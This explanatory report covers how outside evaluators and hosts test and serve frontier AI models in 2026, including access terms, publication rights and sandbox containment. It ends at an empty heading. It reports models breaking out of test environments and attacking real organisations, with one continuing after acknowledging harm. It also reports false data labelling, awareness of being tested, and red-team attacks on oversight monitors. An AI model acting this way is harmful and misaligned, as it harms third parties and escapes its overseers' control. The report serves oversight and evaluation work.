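# Outside auditors and hosts of frontier AI: whether standards are the same across contractors

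## Who tests and who hosts frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance on a broad set of capability benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers. A developer decides whether to release its model, but shares much of the work around that decision with evaluators and hosts. Evaluators, which may be nonprofits, companies or government institutes, test the model or examine the developer's safety work from outside. Hosts run the model on their own machines and serve it to users. OpenAI hosts its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon host them too.

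### What developers hand over

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model questions or a longer task, often with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a harness supplies the prompts and tools and records the model's actions. Some tests measure a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying about completed work or acting outside the assigned task.

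Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to break a model or the safeguards around it, which include monitoring, customer checks and classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers). METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit evaluator's list of publications, includes two such exercises from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and another later spent three weeks on OpenAI's system with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

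METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company gives its own account of the dangers its models pose. METR's reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report are dated 20 October and 5 November, so they came out well after the report itself.

Hosting a model requires more trust than testing it, because a host needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. An evaluator can often work through a connection to the developer's machines instead.

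### Why use outsiders at all

AI companies use outside testers partly for their expertise, which is the easiest reason to document. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, it drew its biology tests from several outside groups, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied 322 virology questions. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test on viral proteins, and Velocity Bio provided unpublished laboratory data. The 36 experts SecureBio recruited scored 22.1% on average on the virology questions, and Astra scored 55.78%. An AI company would struggle to write questions at that level, or find people to check them, using only its own staff.

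Brundage and colleagues' main reason for outside testing is independence. Developers want to release their models, which puts pressure on their safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. An evaluator who works with several developers can compare them and apply lessons from one to the next. Many of Brundage's coauthors work for evaluators, including METR, so part of this case comes from people who would do the auditing. Firmer evidence comes from pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Independence is also a matter of degree. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge, as the California legislator Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

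AI developers use outside hosts for their capacity. A bank or retailer that already keeps its systems with a cloud company wants the model there too, under the same logins and network rules. Capacity is much less of a reason to use outside evaluators, because they are tiny.

### The evaluators and their size

Nonprofits do much of the published work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception by models, does comparable work.

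Commercial evaluators tend to come from computer security. One of them, Irregular, measures whether models can break into real software and hardware. Another, Gray Swan, develops automated attacks designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

Consulting firms are new to testing frontier models. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture would become its first embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* noted that Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Accounting firms are discussed mostly as an example to follow, since Brundage and colleagues would borrow much from how financial auditors work. In an audit, which they define more broadly than an evaluation, the auditor examines a company's claims and practices against stated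 criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI also helps fund METR, a nonprofit tester, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help.

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, a prominent one, announced in October 2024 that its share of a $38 million award for a project with the research institute RAND was about $17 million (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and moving contractors into full-time jobs.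 In November 2026 its website still named only 25 technical and 7 operations staff, apart from its leadership and policy people.

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people and raise tens of billions of dollars in a funding round. METR's $71 million is less than 1% of one such round, and METR is probably better funded than most nonprofits in the field. The three-week attacks on monitoring systems, with one person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, suggest how few people do outside testing.

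### The hosts

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts its own models. OpenAI, for example, runs the models behind ChatGPT, its coding product Codex, and its API, which other companies' software uses to call a model. The same company then trains the model, sets the safeguards and monitors the traffic.

Large clouds resell models from several developers, Microsoft through a service called Foundry and Amazon Web Services (AWS) through one called Bedrock. A single cloud may also serve one model in more than one way. AWS offers Astra at two endpoints, the network addresses at which a host serves a model. AWS's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* shows that one operates only in Oregon, while the other takes requests from 17 regions and can route them anywhere in the world.

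Independent hosts matter for open-weight models, those whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can host such a model without a contract with the developer, or even the developer's knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Brundage and colleagues define frontier models as those within a year of the state of the art, so the best open-weight models qualify. Their audit proposals mostly concern closed models, and they accept that only some also apply to open-weight models.

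### One model from test to sale

Many organisations stand between a trained model and its users, as in the case of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI classed it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported results from these outside testers, among others. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison.

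| Evaluator | Subject of the test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack the model | Version with safeguards on; 1,810 attacks | 8.5% estimated attack success within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI | Whether the model attacks forbidden targets during a hard cyber task | Simulated tools and network | Such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly |
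| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and design | Several versions, one of them trained not to refuse; classifiers off for capability tests | 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen |
| Irregular | Attacks on real software and hardware | Isolated machines without public internet | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

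Each row is a point where another organisation's practices took over. The evaluator ran the test, and its choices about networks and tools affected what the model could do. OpenAI said that Irregular's machines had no public internet access, based on what Irregular reported. Evaluators also worked with different model versions, some with safeguards and some without.

They also differed in how much weight they put on their results. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded more firmly that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model had not broken into any fully hardened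 target.

The findings then went back to OpenAI, where an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for public launch. Release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access within days through paid ChatGPT plans, its API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra varies a little even within its own service. In ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses interface, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end many conversations. This monitoring does not cover the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

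Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch through a limited-access programme, with Microsoft's own identity management, content filtering and monitoring tools around the model. Microsoft leaves each customer responsible for choosing and configuring the controls that suit its use. Amazon made Astra generally available to its customers on 8 September and serves it with its own inference engine, the software that runs the model, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Both companies list a basic price for worldwide service of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens.

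Cognition, a software company, announced through OpenAI that it was building Astra into its coding agent Devin on launch day. A programmer who uses Devin depends on Cognition's harness, OpenAI's training and whichever host serves the model. The products also change. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Test results from before the launch may not hold for these agents.

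### Three questions about contractors

To compare standards across so many organisations, it helps to ask first whether the same written rules bind every contractor. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which binds only those that sign up to it.

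Contractors that share a rule may still differ in practice, because they can apply it differently or fail to meet it. SecureBio's work on Astra is a small example. AEF-1 indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five, and SecureBio disclosed that it got four, as NPR reported. For hosts, the equivalent question is whether a customer who calls Astra through Bedrock gets the same model behaviour and monitoring as one who uses ChatGPT.

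The hardest thing to establish is whether safety outcomes differ between contractors. Comparing their practices doesn't settle this, because uneven practices might do no harm and a shared practice might fail everywhere. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test machines connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI's agents also broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, but the cause was different. An accident at one contractor therefore cannot show by itself that the choice of contractor mattered. Showing that requires comparing several evaluators on the same task, or one model on several hosts.

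## What evaluators may see, say and be paid

The contract between a developer and an evaluator determines which systems the evaluator's staff can access, whom they can question and what they can publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced programmes for embedded evaluators and disclosed some of the conditions. The conditions differ between the two companies and among the evaluators at each.

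### From remote tests to work on site

Most earlier evaluations took place remotely and late in a model's development. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and describes them as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. Evaluators often had little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

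For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, the developer approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. The developers therefore controlled much of the evidence readers would see.

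Evaluators wanted to work inside the companies because they couldn't answer some questions from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues in detail that some of the worst risks of losing control arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment, which nobody can learn by prompting the model. Apollo added that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the final version evaluators usually receive.

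OpenAI tried out an embedded arrangement that summer, in the exercise by METR and Redwood Research on its monitoring system. Each nonprofit had one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI told them it had patched the new vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

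OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the visit ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this limit on publication and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of the summary therefore cannot judge how much OpenAI removed or whether the missing parts would change their view. Both nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

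A separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack had even less time on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and two further visits brought the total to six days. They had more material than they had time to read, so they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

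### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers the company is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

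METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams use. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the network's design) remain off limits.

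Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can then say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks that was justified, without revealing the content. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat too favorable, because banks do not choose their supervisors.

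SecureBio, the evaluator with the most specialised knowledge of biology, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. For now, SecureBio needs permission to publish on biology, while METR can publish its own findings without permission. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

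Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage. Anthropic says it would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. It has said only that its partnerships other than the one with METR come with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

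On 22 September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists general protocols that include a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. Each assessor has its own scope within these protocols.

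Apollo's terms are the most detailed in public. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

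- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For this work, Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, as well as the results of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Its access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

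Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. This improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose such gaps on their own authority.

Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are more tightly restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could look for proof in the logs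 or ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If Apollo found no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also makes it harder for employees to raise matters that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints and read both the records of the model's attempts at tasks and the run's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those bounds. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of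 OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps and possible improvements in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, Mother Jones reported.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its staff will monitor training runs and help to debug unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Help with debugging may well make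 models safer, but outsiders cannot treat it as an independent check as they can Apollo's reports.

The table compares the terms. A dash marks an unknown.

| Arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Right to publish | Redactions | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | — | With Anthropic's approval | — | — | — |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Without approval | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | No fee | — |
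| Faculty at Anthropic | Less than METR's | — | Less than METR's | — | — | — |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Code and documents on monitoring | Some technical staff | Broad summary | At OpenAI's choice; evaluators could not disclose them | No fee to METR; Redwood — | 21 July to 11 August |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Checkpoints, code and training records for agreed claims | Staff on OpenAI's list | Two reports | Confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | — | Four months |
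| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | — | After redaction | Confidential material | No fee | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | After redaction | Confidential material | — | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | — | Some findings, as work proceeds | Confidential material | — | — |

### Who pays for the work

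Payment is the least transparent part of these agreements. METR is the exception, since it refuses company money, including for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For the other evaluators, it is unclear whether the developer pays a fee, covers costs or contributes only staff time and computing.

Free access is still valuable because running thousands of long tasks on a frontier model would be expensive at normal prices, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's results could decline to renew it. OpenAI is also supplying the tools and computing for Apollo's tests. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still depends on developers for access. Some experts cited by NDTV worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. Proposals to stop audited companies from choosing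 and paying their auditors would go further than any of the current agreements.

METR has also evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, without either company's involvement. It did not need their help, and it got no private information about how they train or monitor their models.

### Three levels of access

Terms such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" are hard to compare. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale based on how far evaluators can see into a model and how much they learn about it.

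AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The prompts may go to a version trained not to refuse, so SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra would still count as black-box. On this scale, AL1 is suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

AL2 adds grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals) and substantial information on subjects such as training data and safeguards. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. AL2 is meant for releases with a significant jump in capability.

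AL3 gives the evaluator white-box access and comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and fine-tune the model (train it further). Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

The agreements of autumn 2026 can be placed on the scale only roughly. Apollo and METR at OpenAI are nearest to AL2. They can query checkpoints, which is only black-box access, but the training and monitoring records they can see go well beyond minimal information. Transluce is between AL1 and AL2. Goodfire has AL3-level access to the model's internals, but OpenAI has been vague about what else Goodfire will see. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to AL3 overall, but its information is not comprehensive because it excludes the model's architecture,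 and its access to internal tools may not include permission to retrain a model.

SecureBio's current work for Anthropic is at the bottom of the scale or off it, because a reviewer can assess a chapter without access to the model. Faculty's terms give too little detail to place its work. The summer pilot is also hard to place because METR and Redwood studied a monitoring system rather than a model, but the code and documents they saw were at least comparable to the information about a model that AL2 includes.

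#### One claim at three levels

An evaluator with AL1 access can disprove the claim that a model does not covertly work against its developer if it catches the model doing so. If the evaluator catches nothing, the conclusion is much weaker, partly because of sample size. In one of Apollo's tests of Astra, the model gave false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator with time for only 500 independent runs would have about a 43% chance of seeing no false labels. The model might also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

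AL2 helps with both problems. Log-probabilities can show that a model assigned a small probability to a harmful step it never took, so the evaluator need not wait for a rare event. Training records can show whether deception earned rewards, and monitoring records show what the model did during ordinary work for the company. An evaluator could then conclude that training did not visibly encourage subversion and that the monitors recorded none. The evaluator still could not rule out behaviour that the monitors missed or that fell outside the records the developer handed over.

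With AL3 access, the evaluator can intervene in the model. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points to white-box steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity as it runs. If they suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and its behaviour stays the same, good results become more convincing. This works even when the model's written reasoning never mentions that awareness, in which case a black-box evaluator could not see it. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Even so, good results would show only that determined efforts found no subversion in the versions and situations examined.

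An evaluator with no model access can sometimes reach a useful conclusion by checking a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about risk. Part of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and framing. A review like this can show that the evidence for safety is weak without establishing that the model is dangerous.

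None of the levels covers publication. An evaluator could have every form of access at AL3 and the public could still learn nothing from its work, if the contract allowed it to report only to the developer.

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The concern has some basis, because the facts that bear on a model's risks, such as how the developer trained it, are often the ones a competitor would most like to know. Companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take what they learn to rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

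Charnock and colleagues list ways to reduce that risk that other industries already use: temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, logs of who opened which file and limits on what each person can see. METR (2026) sorts its own information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and restricts who knows what. OpenAI's use of company devices and escorts in the summer pilot shows that a developer can give access to sensitive code while keeping tight control of it. However, each measure takes staff time, and none can stop a determined leaker from remembering a good idea and passing it on.

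METR proposed minimum terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should let evaluators disclose limits on their access and any redactions. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's published terms for METR meet much of this. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI meets the disclosure term, but its list of approved staff is hard to reconcile with private interviews.

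Secrecy about redactions seems the hardest restriction to defend on commercial grounds. An evaluator can say that a paragraph on training methods is missing without revealing the method. Anthropic accepted such disclosure for METR, and OpenAI accepted a version of it for Apollo. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, so at least some of the earlier demands were evidently negotiable.

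### The argument over employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were narrow and that evaluators had no access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

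OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, argued that assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

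That last point has some force, because an evaluator with one question about one training run does not need to read the whole company's messages. But it is a weaker defence of the promise itself, because Altman had already named an employee as the standard. An employee who hears something worrying in one team can usually ask another, while an assessor whose contract fixes the claims, models and people in advance has much less room to discover a problem that nobody thought to include.

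Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible evaluators without being forced to, but says it has not kept Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord without mentioning the September promise. OpenAI could be meeting the accord's looser commitment while retreating from its own.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety made critics more suspicious. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluators. When the November terms came out, Korbak called Altman's pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to abandon quietly. In the NPR story, OpenAI maintains that the programme is real and will expand. The story does not give the company's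 reason for the dismissals, so it does not establish that they had anything to do with evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated the firings as a sign that self-policing is dangerous, but he runs an organisation that supports whistleblowers and was arguing a case.

Complaints from the evaluators carry more weight, since they know the contracts and have reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In November Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo was publicly unhappy by 4 December. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI was interpreting the job as a single part of the training of a single model. Apollo had already judged that the terms fell below its own bar for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its access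 was not comparable to an employee's.

It is unclear from the report whether OpenAI cut the scope after signing or Apollo had always wanted more than it got. OpenAI's plan has two stages, so wider access could still follow. If it does not, Apollo may be able to say whether one stretch of training rewarded subversion, but it would have little basis for judging whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, which is the claim closest to what happened at Hugging Face.

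## Keeping test environments isolated: the Irregular incidents and others

Cybersecurity tests carry a risk that most evaluations do not, because the evaluator asks the model to attack something. In 2026, models from four developers attacked real organisations during tests at one contractor, Irregular. Models also escaped an environment that OpenAI ran itself, and misused internet access that UK AISI had deliberately given them. These cases are the most direct evidence available on whether safety depends on who runs a test.

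### Testing with the safeguards off

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the test network to retrieve hidden information, the flag. A model on general release would not get far, because the developer's classifiers block this kind of work. When Anthropic later ran its released models' classifiers over transcripts of such tests, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. An evaluator who left the classifiers on would therefore learn very little about the model.

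Evaluators want to know what a model can do without its classifiers, since a determined attacker may find a way around them. Developers therefore let evaluators test with the classifiers and the usual monitoring switched off. The model may keep its safety training, as Anthropic's models did at Irregular. Apart from that training, the only protection is containment, the measures that keep a model's actions inside its test environment.

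Containment starts with a sandbox, an isolated set of machines on which the model's commands run. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a common design in which the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model requests. The toolkit's protocol divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model can use, whether it can break out onto the machine that runs the sandbox, and what it can reach over the network. CAISI, METR and Apollo have adopted parts of the toolkit.

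A good sandbox still needs people to check it. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. They cover most of what containment needs:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the evaluator keeps the keys for that connection elsewhere.
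- Before an evaluation begins, the evaluator verifies the isolation and has the model itself try to get out, under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task often looks for other routes.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and phrases the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is a rule, while "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
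- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Someone also has to decide how much isolation each test needs and be accountable for that decision. UK AISI's toolkit assigns this to a senior responsible owner, who decides case by case with the technical lead. Anthropic's list does not assign it to anyone.

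Defining a test's scope clearly helps a great deal. In UK AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, attacks on forbidden targets almost disappeared once the rules more explicitly excluded internet access. But a developer that runs a test thousands of times cannot rely on instructions alone.

### Anthropic's incidents at Irregular

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and all three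 happened in Irregular's test environment. Each incident involved a different model and a different fictional scenario.

All three incidents had the same cause. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. While looking for a way to reach the flag, Claude came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

The consequences differed a good deal:

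- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.
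- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not detected the activity, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the machines were online. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

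Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a second review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

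Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs took place at Irregular, or how many had an open connection, so the rate within the faulty environment could have been much higher than 1 in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the number of affected runs to seven, but the seventh came from outside the original search, so dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe that their environment was simulated. By September it thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was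 unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The damage from an open connection therefore depends partly on which model finds it, so it is harder to judge a contractor by the damage alone.

### What the other three developers disclosed

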